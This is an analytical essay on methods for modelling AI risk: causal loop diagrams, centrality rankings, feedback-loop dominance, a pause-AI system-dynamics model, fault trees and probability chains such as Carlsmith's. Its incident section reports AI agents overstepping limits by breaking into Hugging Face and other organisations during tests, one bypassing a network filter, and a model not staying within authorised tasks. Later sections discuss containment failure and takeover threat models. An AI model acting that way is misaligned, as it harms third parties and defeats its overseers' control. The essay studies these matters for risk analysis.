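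Misalignment Potential has one path to existential catastrophe with two strong arrows and another with a strong arrow and a weak one. Transition Turbulence has two paths, each with a medium arrow and a strong one. Which factor ranks higher depends on the numbers the funder assigns to "strong", "medium" and "weak".

| Weak, medium, strong | Misalignment | Turbulence | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
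| 1, 2, 3 | 3 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 12 | 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 12 | Neither |
| 1, 3, 9 | 9 × 9 + 9 × 1 = 90 | 3 × 9 + 3 × 9 = 54 | Misalignment |
| 1, 4, 5 | 5 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 30 | 4 × 5 + 4 × 5 = 40 | Turbulence |

All three sets of numbers respect the order of the labels, so nothing in the graph makes one of them right. A little algebra shows what the result depends on. Call the three weights w, m and s. Misalignment scores s² + sw and turbulence scores 2ms. Dividing both by s leaves s + w against 2m, so misalignment comes first only if

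m < (s + w)/2

Misalignment ranks first if "medium" is closer to "weak" than to "strong", and turbulence ranks first if "medium" is closer to "strong". If "medium" is equally likely to lie anywhere between the two, each cause has an even chance of ranking first, so the labels give no basis for ranking one above the other.

Labels alone are enough to rank some of the causes. A cause with two paths made entirely of strong arrows would rank above turbulence under any scoring, because each of its paths is stronger than the corresponding path from turbulence. A modeller who wants a complete ranking has to supply the distances between the labels, and should say where those distances came from.

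Whole-number weights also make longer paths score higher. Suppose somebody adds an intermediate step to the path from misalignment, so that it has three strong arrows instead of two. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the path's product rises from 9 to 27 and the total for misalignment from 12 to 30. The tie with turbulence disappears, although the diagram has only been changed to describe one mechanism in more detail. Changes in probability don't have this problem because none of them can be larger than 1, so an extra step can only weaken a path or leave it unchanged.

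Replacing the labels with scores out of 100 doesn't necessarily help. A reader of the Longterm Wiki table who wants the factors that are both important and easy to change could multiply the two scores or add them. Technical AI Safety comes first and Biological Threat Exposure second either way, but Recursive AI Capabilities comes sixth with multiplication and third with addition. Multiplying makes sense if a score of 80 means twice as much impact as a score of 40, but the table gives no reason to think so, and some of the scores may be guesses.

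### Finding leverage points

Some researchers avoid weights altogether and look for leverage points in the pattern of arrows. They borrow measures of centrality from the study of social networks, where a well-connected person can spread news quickly or control who hears it. Betweenness centrality measures how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. Closeness centrality is higher when the average distance between a node and the rest, counted in arrows, is shorter:

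closeness = (number of other nodes) / (sum of their distances)

The reasoning is that causal influence fades along a chain, so a factor on many short chains should have the most effect.

The toy graph from the first section shows that these measures can miss the difference between a balancing loop and a reinforcing one. For each of its six nodes, there are 20 ordered pairs of other nodes. Compute and capability each lie on the shortest path for 14 of those pairs, so they seem to be the leverage points. The other four nodes each score 4.5, with the half coming from a pair that has two equally short paths. If the minus on the arrow from restrictions to compute became a plus, so that tighter rules led to more chips, the balancing loop would become a reinforcing one, but every score would stay the same.

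Closeness can measure how easily a node reaches the others or how easily the others reach it, and the two measures can rank nodes differently. In the toy graph, capability reaches the other five nodes most easily, in an average of 1.8 arrows, while compute is the easiest node to reach, also at an average of 1.8. Crielaard, Quax and colleagues (2023) warn in *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams* that NetworkX, a popular software package for this work, measures how easy a node is to reach unless the user changes the function. Someone using that default to look for the best place to intervene would get compute, when the measure they intended gives capability.

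Crielaard and colleagues tested whether centrality results stay stable when people draw the same system in different ways. Their system links people's weight to what their community regards as a normal weight. In the baseline diagram, people compare their body mass index (BMI) with the BMI they consider ideal and change how much they eat and exercise. Their weight then affects the group's norm, which affects the BMI they consider ideal. The researchers drew four other versions that a competent modeller could defend.

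| Version | What changes from the baseline |
|---|---|
| More steps | Energy intake, energy expenditure and resting metabolism explain how behaviour changes BMI |
| More steps and parameters | The same steps, plus the age, height and weight needed to calculate them |
| Simplified | Eating and exercise become one node, so two feedback loops become one |
| Pruned | The gap between actual and ideal BMI disappears as a node, and its two components act on behaviour directly |

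The pruned version is the cleanest test because the missing node only represented a subtraction. A simulation built from either diagram would have the same equations and give the same results, so any difference in ranking between the two must come from how the diagram was drawn.

Only six factors appear in all five diagrams, so the researchers compared the rankings of those six. They calculated betweenness and closeness twice, once following the direction of the arrows and once ignoring it, because published studies do both. Three of the four resulting measures ranked the factors differently from one diagram to another. The fourth, closeness with directions, ranked the same factor first among the six in every diagram except the simplified one. Crielaard and colleagues suspect that this was a coincidence and that a different measure might have been the most consistent in another set of diagrams.

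Ignoring the arrows' directions also changed the results within a single diagram. Directed and undirected betweenness agreed in two of the five diagrams, and directed and undirected closeness agreed in none.

These shifts would change the advice to a government. In the baseline diagram, the group's norm ranks above individual BMI by betweenness, which suggests a campaign across the whole community. The version with more steps differs only in describing the biology in more detail, but there individual BMI ranks above the norm, which suggests helping people one at a time to change their diet.

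We can't tell from five diagrams of one small system how often this happens. But Crielaard and colleagues also identify six conflicts between the assumptions behind the measures and the contents of a causal loop diagram. These conflicts would remain even if the rankings were stable. The last column gives examples of them from AI risk.

| What the measures assume | What a causal loop diagram contains | Example |
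|---|---|---|
| Influence runs both ways along an arrow (in the versions that ignore direction) | Each arrow has one direction | Racing and a recession both cause turbulence, which does not mean that racing causes recessions |
| Signs make no difference | Some arrows push up and others push down | Government use of AI gets credit for two paths even if their effects cancel |
| Influence takes the shortest path | A change spreads along every path and can return to strengthen or weaken itself | More compute also raises capability through the revenue that pays for further compute |
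| Nodes differ only in their position | Factors come from different domains and act at different speeds | A treaty and one company's testing budget rank equally if the arrows around them look alike |
| Nodes don't overlap | One factor can be part of another | The AI Transition Model has both "Governance" and "AI Governance" |
| Each intervention happens alone | Policies often come in combinations that affect one another | A limit on chips could make a testing rule work better or make it redundant |

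The second and third conflicts seem the most damaging for AI risk, where the arguments are mostly about feedback and about policies that help in one way and harm in another. A funder can't use a measure that ignores signs to decide whether to increase or reduce a factor.

Some evidence from other fields suggests that central nodes can be poor targets. Crielaard and colleagues cite a study in which removing a structurally important person from a social network made the network stronger. In networks of psychological symptoms, a central symptom does not necessarily predict much about how the other symptoms will behave.

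Better measures might fix some of this. Crielaard and colleagues mention weighted arrows, negative weights and eigenvector centrality. Eigenvector centrality scores a node highly if it is connected to other high-scoring nodes, and it has tracked causal influence reasonably well in acyclic graphs. But if the weights are verbal labels turned into numbers, the ranking will again depend on which number is assigned to "medium". And no weight on a single arrow can represent an effect that depends on a third factor. In their example, fewer cars lead to more cycling only in places built for cycling.

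The search for one powerful node may also be too narrow. Donella Meadows, whose work on leverage points is the best known, counted a system's rules, its goals and the way of thinking behind it as leverage points, along with the strength of its feedback loops. For example, an AI company's rule that it will pause only when it has a large lead affects how several nodes respond to one another. A ranking of nodes would miss this rule unless the modeller had drawn it as a node.

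### Screening before simulation

Centrality has become popular largely because it needs no data beyond the diagram and always produces a ranking. Crielaard and colleagues found 29 papers that used network analysis to look for leverage points in causal loop diagrams, 22 of them from 2021 or later. More recently, *Mapping determinants of alternative protein food intake across 13 European countries* looks for leverage points in 17 maps of food systems by choosing factors with high eigenvector centrality that also score highly for closeness and betweenness. Requiring high scores on several measures guards against the quirks of any one measure, but not against faults they share, such as ignoring signs.

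A more modest use of ranking is to narrow down a long list of factors. A 2026 conference proposal, *Screening potential leverage points in complex systems using an analytical framework*, uses a form of eigenvector centrality, along with influence and dependence scores, to pick out candidates from a large diagram. It then examines which feedback loops each candidate belongs to. It explicitly does not claim that a diagram alone can prove that a leverage point exists, and leaves that proof to a later simulation.

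That avoids the worst mistake, since a bad candidate would fail in the simulation, but it doesn't recover a good candidate that the screen has already rejected. If adding a few steps to a diagram can lower a factor's rank, the screen can reject a real leverage point because of how somebody drew the diagram. The modeller could reduce this danger by screening several defensible versions of the diagram and keeping any factor that ranks highly in at least one. With only 22 factors, as in the AI Transition Model, it would be safer to skip the screening and try changing every factor in the simulation.

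A rough simulation is possible even without data. *Diagrams-to-Dynamics (D2D)*, another conference abstract, describes a method that needs only the arrows, their signs and a label marking each node as a stock, a flow or other intermediate variable, or a constant. The software draws many random sets of strengths that match the arrows' signs, then simulates the same intervention under each set. A factor that has a large effect in nearly every run is a better candidate for intervention than one that has a large effect only under certain combinations of strengths.

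Rankings from *Diagrams-to-Dynamics (D2D)* agreed more closely with those of a model fitted to data than rankings based on centrality did. That is encouraging, though its developers say it needs more validation. The fitted model used the same diagram and node labels, so the comparison could not reveal a missing arrow or one with the wrong sign. Before applying D2D to the AI Transition Model, a modeller would have to restore the loops that the style guide forbids and replace nodes such as "Companies" with quantities that can rise and fall.

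## Tracing feedback loops and simulating them

To work out what a graph with loops implies, a modeller lists the loops, finds their signs and asks which has the largest effect at a given time. The diagram is enough for the first two steps, but comparing the loops' effects requires numbers, and a small change in those numbers can determine whether growth levels off or continues indefinitely.

### Listing the loops

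Tracking AI Course's *Winner-Takes-All* (2026) is a good diagram to practise on. It is teaching material about whether one AI company will gain a permanent lead over the others, so its arrows are claims for students to examine rather than evidence about the industry.

The diagram has 17 nodes and 24 arrows. You can list its loops by hand by starting at one node, following every arrow out of it, and writing down each route that returns without passing through any other node twice. You then delete that node and repeat the search on what remains. In this diagram, one search from Model Capability is enough because every loop passes through it. Every other node has exactly one arrow out, so each of the eight arrows leaving Model Capability belongs to exactly one loop.

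| Loop | Route from Model Capability back to itself | Minus signs | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Code quality → research productivity | 0 | Reinforcing |
| R2 | Autonomous research → discovery of new architectures | 0 | Reinforcing |
| R3 | Market share → capital → compute | 0 | Reinforcing |
| R4 | User adoption → proprietary data | 0 | Reinforcing |
| B1 | Compute demand → compute scarcity | 1 | Balancing |
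| B2 | Model complexity → difficulty of evaluation | 1 | Balancing |
| B3 | Visibility → adoption by competitors | 1 | Balancing |
| B4 | Cost of running the model → user adoption → proprietary data | 1 | Balancing |

The course's list gives a shorter route for B4, from user adoption directly to Model Capability, but the diagram has no such arrow. The step the list omits has a plus sign, so B4 is balancing with or without it. The step does affect the loop's speed, because an expensive model loses users at once, but losing their data only matters when the company trains its next model.

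Few graphs are this easy to trace. *Finding the Loops that Matter* (2020) reports 43,722,744 loops in Urban Dynamics, a well-known model of a city. Computers have been able to list the loops in small models since the 1970s, but for a model that large, the practical approach is to search for the important ones.

Listing the loops also reveals mistakes that checking the signs alone would miss. In B3, a minus arrow runs from adoption by competitors to Model Capability, on the grounds that copying erodes the leader's relative advantage. But the diagram defines Model Capability as the quality of a frontier model, and copying a model doesn't make it worse. The arrow should probably go to market share instead. The loop would still be balancing, but it would run through lost customers, lower revenue and fewer chips, which could take years.

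The diagram also lacks an arrow from capital to compute scarcity, even though *Winner Takes All?* (2026), the article that accompanies it, claims that a company with plenty of capital can partly escape the shortage of compute. The arrow's sign would depend on what "scarcity" means. If it means the market price of chips, more capital raises it, and the new loop through market share and capital is balancing. If it means how hard it is for this one company to get chips, more capital lowers it, and the loop is reinforcing because it has two minus signs.

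### Which loop dominates, and when

*Winner Takes All?* rates the strength of each loop as of May 2026. It calls the compute and evaluation constraints "very strong", the code-quality loop "strong" and the autonomous-research loop "emerging", and concludes that the industry is close to a tipping point but has not reached it. It gives no measurements for these ratings, so another reader could rate the same loops differently and reach the opposite conclusion. Its list of three signs to watch for is more useful, and includes a laboratory improving its training systems faster than its human researchers plausibly could. But it claims that dominance has shifted if two of the three signs appear together, without explaining why two would be enough.

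Dominance does have exact definitions. For a loop with one stock x and one inflow, Richardson (1984), in *Loop Polarity, Loop Dominance, and the Concept of Dominant Polarity*, takes the sign of the derivative of the inflow with respect to x. The loop is reinforcing if a larger stock increases the inflow and balancing if a larger stock reduces it. Suppose a product spreads by word of mouth through a market of N people, and x of them have adopted it:

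dx/dt = r × x × (1 − x/N)

The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to x is

r × (1 − 2x/N)

This is positive until half the market has adopted the product and negative afterwards. The reinforcing loop, in which adopters recruit more adopters, therefore dominates up to the halfway point, and then the balancing loop takes over as adopters run out of people to recruit. Adoption is fastest when dominance switches between the loops.

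Models with several stocks need a more general measure. Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019), in *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, call a loop or group of loops dominant if it accounts for at least half of the change in all the model's stocks over a chosen period. They first score each arrow by how much of its target's change came from its source. Suppose z = 2x + y, x rises from 5 to 7, and y rises from 4 to 5. Then z rises from 14 to 19. The change in x alone would have raised z by 4, so the arrow from x scores 4/5 and the arrow from y scores 1/5. Arrows from flows to stocks need a slightly different formula, based on each flow's size relative to the net flow. The modeller multiplies the scores around a loop, signs included, to get the loop's score, then divides that by the sum of the absolute values of all the loop scores to get the loop's share.

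In a test of the method on a word-of-mouth model with a million people and one initial adopter, the reinforcing loop's share was 100% after one year, 53.5% after 9.5 years, 48.8% after 9.625 years and zero after 15 years. The share fell below half when adoption stopped speeding up, as Richardson's approach predicts.

These shares come from a simulation in which each adopter has 100 contacts a year, and 1.5% of contacts with people who haven't adopted lead to an adoption. Halving the number of contacts would move the turning point from just under ten years to about 19. Making the market ten times larger would multiply the final number of adopters by ten but delay the turning point by only about 1.6 years. The diagram would look identical in all three cases, so a reader can't use it to work out how fast the product spreads, how many people eventually adopt it, or when growth starts to slow.

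Stocks can also mislead someone tracing a loop by eye. Tracking AI Course marks only Model Capability as a stock, but it defines capital as cash on hand and compute as the total available for training, and both accumulate. As in the toy graph, compute can keep rising while purchases of chips fall, so a reader who expects compute to fall as soon as capital does will conclude too early that the R3 loop has reversed. Richardson recommends drawing boxes around the obvious stocks, and with those in place a reader would at least know to check.

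### Between a diagram and a simulation

Some researchers draw conclusions about a loop's behaviour without giving it any numbers. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, does this for organisations that rely on AI to make forecasts and plan strategy. Suppose government analysts start asking a language model for geopolitical forecasts. Nobody can easily check the forecasts, so mistakes go unnoticed and the analysts come to trust the model. The government then spends less on human forecasting, which makes mistakes even harder to catch and the model harder to give up. Other organisations see the model in wide use and adopt it too. Many organisations are then acting on similar advice, and their bad decisions interact. This makes the world harder to forecast, which increases demand for the model's help.

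Pilditch identifies seven such factors and expects the damage to accelerate as they feed one another. But a reinforcing loop doesn't always cause acceleration. Suppose a rise of 10 percentage points in the use of AI forecasts builds enough trust to add another 5, which adds another 2.5, and so on. The total rise approaches 20 points. The loop doubles the original change, but use would accelerate only if each round added more than the one before. Pilditch notes that simulation is the favoured way to study such systems thoroughly, but doesn't run one. He describes the projections as highly uncertain.

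The conclusion also depends on mistakes staying hidden. If a government acted on an AI forecast and suffered an obvious disaster, trust would probably fall, which would create a balancing loop. Pilditch thinks the lack of clear feedback makes this unlikely. That seems right for long-range strategy but less so for forecasts that events can prove wrong within a few months.

A fuzzy cognitive map gives rough numbers without a full simulation. Experts give each node a level, often between 0 and 1, and each arrow a weight between −1 and 1. Software adds up the weighted inputs to every node, converts each total to a value in the permitted range, and repeats this until the levels stop changing, if they do. The modeller then changes one node and compares the results.

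The arithmetic is easier to follow without the squeezing. Suppose the weight from capability to incidents is 0.8, from incidents to restrictions 0.5, and from restrictions back to capability −0.5. Raising capability by 0.5 raises incidents by 0.4 and restrictions by 0.2, which then lowers capability by 0.1, so restrictions cancel a fifth of the original increase on the first pass. Signs alone couldn't show that fraction, but the weights are still guesses. A round also has no fixed length, so the map can't show whether the restrictions arrive in a month or in ten years.

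### A model of pausing AI

A system-dynamics model includes time. In 2026, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, published one about how governments might come to restrain AI. According to *ai safety camp 11*, the team originally planned to map routes to an international treaty pausing AI development, without assuming that a treaty was the best policy. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, describes the resulting model, which they built in the simulation program Insight Maker.

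The model has three layers. "Reality" covers the technology and the market, "Perception" covers present and expected harms, and "Response" covers politics and regulation. Changes in Reality affect Perception, which affects Response, and regulation then slows development in Reality. Four core feedback structures run through these layers:

- More capable AI attracts investment and provides better tools for research, which makes AI more capable still.
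- Safety researchers use stronger AI to find better ways of controlling it, but the systems they have to control are also getting stronger.
- Stronger AI harms society and becomes harder to control, and public anger then leads to regulation that slows development.
- Activists speed up the step from harm to regulation, while companies with a stake in AI obstruct it.

The team first tried to build the model directly in Insight Maker and ran into many dead ends. They made more progress after writing short accounts of possible loops in plain English. Some members looked for research that supported or contradicted each account, while others drew maps connecting the accounts. Once the team had settled on a map, they turned it into equations. When they struggled to write an equation, it was often because of a gap in their understanding.

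The model had strict rules for including nodes but still became rather complex. Each node had to help complete a loop from one of the accounts, and each account had to concern limits on capability and have research behind it. The rules allowed splitting a node into more detailed parts only if the node mattered to the whole system, its output disagreed with known real-world patterns, and fixing the disagreement required more inputs. These rules are better than adding everything that seems relevant, because a critic can ask which loop a node belongs to. But they could exclude an important outside factor, such as a recession, that AI affects only weakly.

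All the variables run from 0 to 1. For capability, 1 means full AGI, and many of the model's assumptions break down at that point. The common scale simplifies the equations, but some values have no clear meaning. It's hard to say, for example, what would count as public anger of 0.4, or whether 0.8 is twice as much anger.

The model also turns separate incidents into a smooth rate. One major accident every two years becomes half an accident a year, which produces steady, mild anger. In reality there might be no anger for 18 months, then a burst of attention that fades before a legislature can act. A smooth model could be wrong about whether regulation happens at all, even if its accident rate is right.

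The main finding of WillPetillo and colleagues is that the path from stronger AI to regulation has many steps, and each one causes delay and loses some of the pressure to act. In an example with invented numbers, if each of five steps passes on 60% of the pressure, only 8% reaches the end. Removing one step raises that to 13%. If one of the remaining four doubled the pressure, 43% would get through. They suggest a step could increase the pressure if the public reacted more strongly than an incident seemed to justify, or if politicians acted before voters demanded it. They also think transparency laws could matter more than they appear to, because such laws could shorten the time between an incident and the government's response.

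WillPetillo and colleagues have not yet tested the assumptions behind these findings. They rank the speed and openness of responses to incidents among the most powerful factors in the model, but to support that ranking they would need a sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs over reasonable ranges and checks whether the results hold. They lacked the time and tools to do one and left it for later work.

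They also went back and questioned the model's logic when a simulation gave a result they found implausible. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but it makes plausible results weak evidence for the model, since the team had adjusted it until the results looked plausible. WillPetillo and colleagues treat the simulation mainly as a consistency check and say that most of the value came from having to write down what causes what.

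### Capacity and a limiter

The team also made a much smaller model of a growing capacity and something that limits it, such as AI capability and regulation. They report that the outcome depends on how fast the gap between capacity and limiter turns into more limiter, divided by how fast capacity accelerates. Capacity grows exponentially if this ratio is below 1, grows linearly if it equals 1, and levels off if it is above 1. Everything else in the model changes only the timing and the level.

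The following equations are a reconstruction that reproduces this behaviour, and the team's own equations may differ. Let C be capacity, L the limiter and G the gap between them, C − L. Capacity grows at a times the gap and the limiter at k times the gap:

dC/dt = a × G

dL/dt = k × G

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

dG/dt = (a − k) × G

If k is less than a, the gap grows exponentially and takes capacity with it. If k equals a, the gap stays constant, so capacity rises by the same amount every year. If k is greater than a, the gap shrinks towards zero and capacity levels off at

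C₀ + a × G₀/(k − a)

where C₀ and G₀ are the starting values. The table starts with a capacity of 10 and no limiter, and sets a at 0.5 a year.

| k, per year | Capacity after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no response) | 122 | 1,484 | 220,265 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 234 | 2,958 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 60 | 110 |
| 1 | 19.2 | 19.9 | 20.0 |

Halving the strength of the response from 1 to 0.5 removes the ceiling. When k is only just above a, small errors in k change the ceiling a lot. Capacity levels off at 60 if k is 0.6 but at 110 if k is 0.55. Nobody can estimate the strength of a political response that accurately, so a modeller who finds k close to a shouldn't trust any ceiling the model predicts.

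If the limiter starts late, capacity still levels off, but at a higher level. For example, if the limiter does nothing for two years and then responds with k = 1, capacity levels off at 54 instead of 20.

A delay in every response is more serious. Suppose governments act on the gap as it was some time ago, because they need time to notice a problem and pass a law:

dG/dt = a × G(t) − k × G(t − delay)

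With k = 1 and a delay of one year, capacity reaches 26 after about three years, then falls and oscillates until it settles at 20. It overshoots because the limiter responds to the gap of a year earlier, which is smaller than the current gap while capacity is rising. For the same reason, the limiter keeps growing after the gap has closed.

With a delay of two years, capacity reaches 58 before falling, and the swings grow larger each time. Within eight years the model gives a negative capacity, which is meaningless. With k at 1, the swings die out only if the delay is shorter than about 1.2 years. Doubling k cuts that limit to about 0.7 years, because a stronger reaction to old information overshoots by more. If the delay is 1/a (two years here) or longer, no value of k stabilizes the model.

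That limit gets shorter as growth gets faster. If capacity would grow 15-fold a year without a limiter, as effective compute may be doing, 1/a is less than four and a half months, and legislatures seldom act that quickly. The figure is only an illustration, because AI capability is not the same as effective compute, but it supports the team's view that the speed of the response matters as well as its strength.

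The falling part of each swing may not be realistic. Regulators can switch off chips, but developers won't forget how to train a model, and nobody can recall weights people have already downloaded. If capacity can't fall, the overshoot becomes permanent, so the peak matters more than the equilibrium level.

### Incidents and restraint in 2026

Events since July 2026 offer a first look at the loop in which incidents lead to restraint. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

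On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores) for its latest models, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

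Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

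OpenAI paused again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent bypassed a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a much wider pause for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

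| Incident | When the company found or disclosed it | Restraint | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Found 20 July | Two-week training pause, announced 18 August | 29 days to the announcement |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | Disclosed 30 July | Tests halted and some training paused, announced 31 August | 32 days between announcements |
| OpenAI agent gets round a network filter | 20 September | Wider pause, announced by 25 September | At most 5 days |

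The signs match the loop, since restraint followed each incident. The lags are less certain than they look. If OpenAI's first pause, which lasted two weeks, had ended by 18 August, it began within 15 days of the discovery. Anthropic's lag is more than four months if measured from the April tests. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) links the September pause to incidents over the summer, which would make that lag weeks or months too.

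Three episodes are far too few to estimate how strongly incidents cause restraint. Even if they were a fair sample, all three would have led to a pause about one time in 20 if only 37% of incidents did so in general. They probably aren't a fair sample, because the public is more likely to hear about an incident when the company has done something about it. Incidents that changed nothing may be missing.

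OpenAI also had other reasons for caution. On 7 August, it said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework, and it paused some internal work on the model. OpenAI might have slowed down in August even without the Hugging Face attack. Stronger models can cause both more incidents and more caution, so a modeller who attributes all the caution to the incidents will make the arrow from incidents to caution too strong.

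A bad test result can also lead to restraint before a model reaches the public. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorised tasks. A graph should give test results their own arrow to restraint, since a company that tests well could slow down without waiting for an accident.

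It's also unclear how to measure restraint, because a two-week pause, a halt to some tests and a cancelled release have no common unit. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, stopping all growth for two weeks leaves it about 10% lower than it would otherwise have been. OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its training, so its effect was probably smaller, and the company may have made up some of the lost time.

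All of this restraint came from the companies themselves, while the toy graph's loop runs through government restrictions. The White House accord came 11 weeks after the Hugging Face attack, but it is voluntary. A modeller should draw company pauses and government rules as separate nodes, because a company can end its own pause whenever it likes but can't repeal a law. To estimate the arrows into those nodes, researchers would need a record of every serious incident, including those that led to no response, with the dates when each company found the problem, stopped work and started again.

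## Turning a graph into a probability of catastrophe

A signed graph can imply that restrictions on AI make a catastrophe less likely without showing whether the chance is 1% or 50%. To calculate a probability, the modeller has to choose the states each node can be in and the period the forecast covers, then say how likely each state is for every combination of states of the node's causes. The modeller also has to unroll any loops into copies of the nodes at successive dates.

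The following example uses all of these, with invented numbers. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% in a year without restrictions and 0.5% in a year with them. Each year that passes without restrictions or a catastrophe has a 20% chance of ending with an incident that leads governments to impose permanent restrictions. If there are no restrictions at the start, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 11%. Without the loop, restrictions would never arrive and the chance would be 18%.

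The same model gives 2% over one year, 11% over ten and 20% over thirty. Two researchers who agree about every arrow can therefore publish very different figures if they use different periods. Defining the states also loses information. Capability can take any value in a loop diagram, but a probability model usually reduces it to a few states, such as "can automate AI research" and "cannot", and the resulting probability depends on where the modeller sets the boundary between them.

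### AND and OR gates

ASI-PATH, the fault tree that Barrett and Baum published in 2016, contains no probabilities, but its gates determine how they would combine. An AND gate multiplies the probability of each condition, given that the earlier ones hold. For two independent causes with probabilities a and b, an OR gate gives

a + b − a × b

where the last term avoids counting the cases in which both occur twice.

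The tree's top event is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, and six conditions must all hold for it to happen. For the AI to gain a decisive advantage over humanity, superintelligence through self-improvement has to be possible, somebody has to build the first self-improving system, and containment has to fail. For the AI to use that advantage to cause a catastrophe, people have to fail to give it safe goals, it has to fail to develop them by itself, and it has to be impossible to deter. If each condition had a 50% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the catastrophe would have about a 1.6% chance.

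OR gates appear lower down, where there are several ways to meet a condition. For example, the first self-improving system could have a new design or copy a whole human brain. Choosing the wrong gate can matter more than choosing the wrong probability. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail or if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. They then write that the AI gains its advantage if it takes off and nobody contains it. If each safeguard has an independent 30% chance of failing, "or" gives a 51% chance that containment fails and "and" gives 9%. "And" fits their definition of containment better, since either safeguard would be enough to stop the AI from gaining the advantage.

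In one part of their tree, Barrett and Baum mark gates "AND/OR?" to leave the choice open. They list four types of safety measure that developers could build in before self-improvement begins, including safe goals and goals that stay the same as the system changes. Nobody knows whether one type would be enough or all four would be needed. Suppose each has an independent 30% chance of failing. The chance of overall failure is 0.8% if one success is enough, but 76% if all four have to work. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the gate its own probability. Equal odds would produce an estimate of 38%, which is far from the result of either version, so a modeller should report both results as well as the average.

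Fault trees also work best for machines whose parts fail in known ways. An AI system could get round a safeguard in a way that nobody had drawn as a branch, which is one reason Wisakanto and colleagues consider standard fault trees insufficient for AI. ASI-PATH has several catch-all branches labelled "other", but it's hard to see what evidence anyone could use to estimate their probabilities.

### Multiplying a chain of steps

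The best-known probability of an AI catastrophe comes from a simpler structure with only AND gates. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022, first circulated in 2021) breaks the argument into six steps that would all have to happen by 2070, and gives each step a probability that assumes all the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand their situation and outperform people at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
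| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

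In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Doubling either of the 40% steps could produce that change, so a reader can't tell from the total which step he reconsidered.

Small changes to several steps have a large effect. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the product to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8%. Yet few people could say with confidence whether the chance that alignment is so difficult is 30%, 40% or 50%.

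The number of steps can also affect the answer when it shouldn't. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates several of Carlsmith's premises, lists separately the claim that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith's first step already covers much of this. Adding the claim to his chain at 80%, with the other figures unchanged, would lower the total from 5.1% to 4.1% simply by counting the same doubt twice.

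Nate Soares, an AI-safety researcher, objected in 2022 that a chain like this makes catastrophe look unlikely because it requires six things to go wrong. He proposed treating catastrophe as the default and asking what has to go right. If survival needs three successes, each with a 70% chance given the ones before, the probability of survival is 34%. The two framings should agree, since the probability of survival is one minus the probability of catastrophe, but a person can find both sets of figures reasonable even when they conflict. Working through the problem both ways is therefore a good check on whether they have considered all the routes.

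### When risks share a cause

Many steps in these arguments depend on the same questions. MTAIR's 2022 report tried to represent this by joining several debates in one model. It started with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, which informed modules on how people might build human-level AI and how quickly it might improve. Other modules covered whether training would produce systems with goals of their own, how much safety research could help, and how people might lose control. The software could accept probabilities, so changing an early assumption would change every estimate that depended on it. Someone who estimated these quantities in separate papers could easily assume fast progress in one and slow progress in another.

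Ignoring a shared cause can make an estimate much too high or too low. Take two routes to a disaster, each with a 10% chance:

| | Independent | Fully dependent |
|---|---|---|
| At least one happens | 19% | 10% |
| Both happen | 1% | 10% |

Wrongly assuming that the two routes are independent nearly doubles the estimate if either route is enough for the disaster, but makes it ten times too low if the disaster requires both. The second error is more dangerous for AI safety, since developers often rely on several safeguards and expect at least one to work.

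A short lead over rivals could produce this kind of dependence. A company that feels it has no time may cut both testing and security, so its tests miss a dangerous ability and its defences fail to stop somebody from stealing the model. Say the lead is short in 20% of cases. Each failure then has a 42% chance, compared with 2% when the lead is longer. Both failures still have a 10% chance overall, since

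0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.10

But the chance that both happen is

0.2 × 0.42² + 0.8 × 0.02² = 0.036

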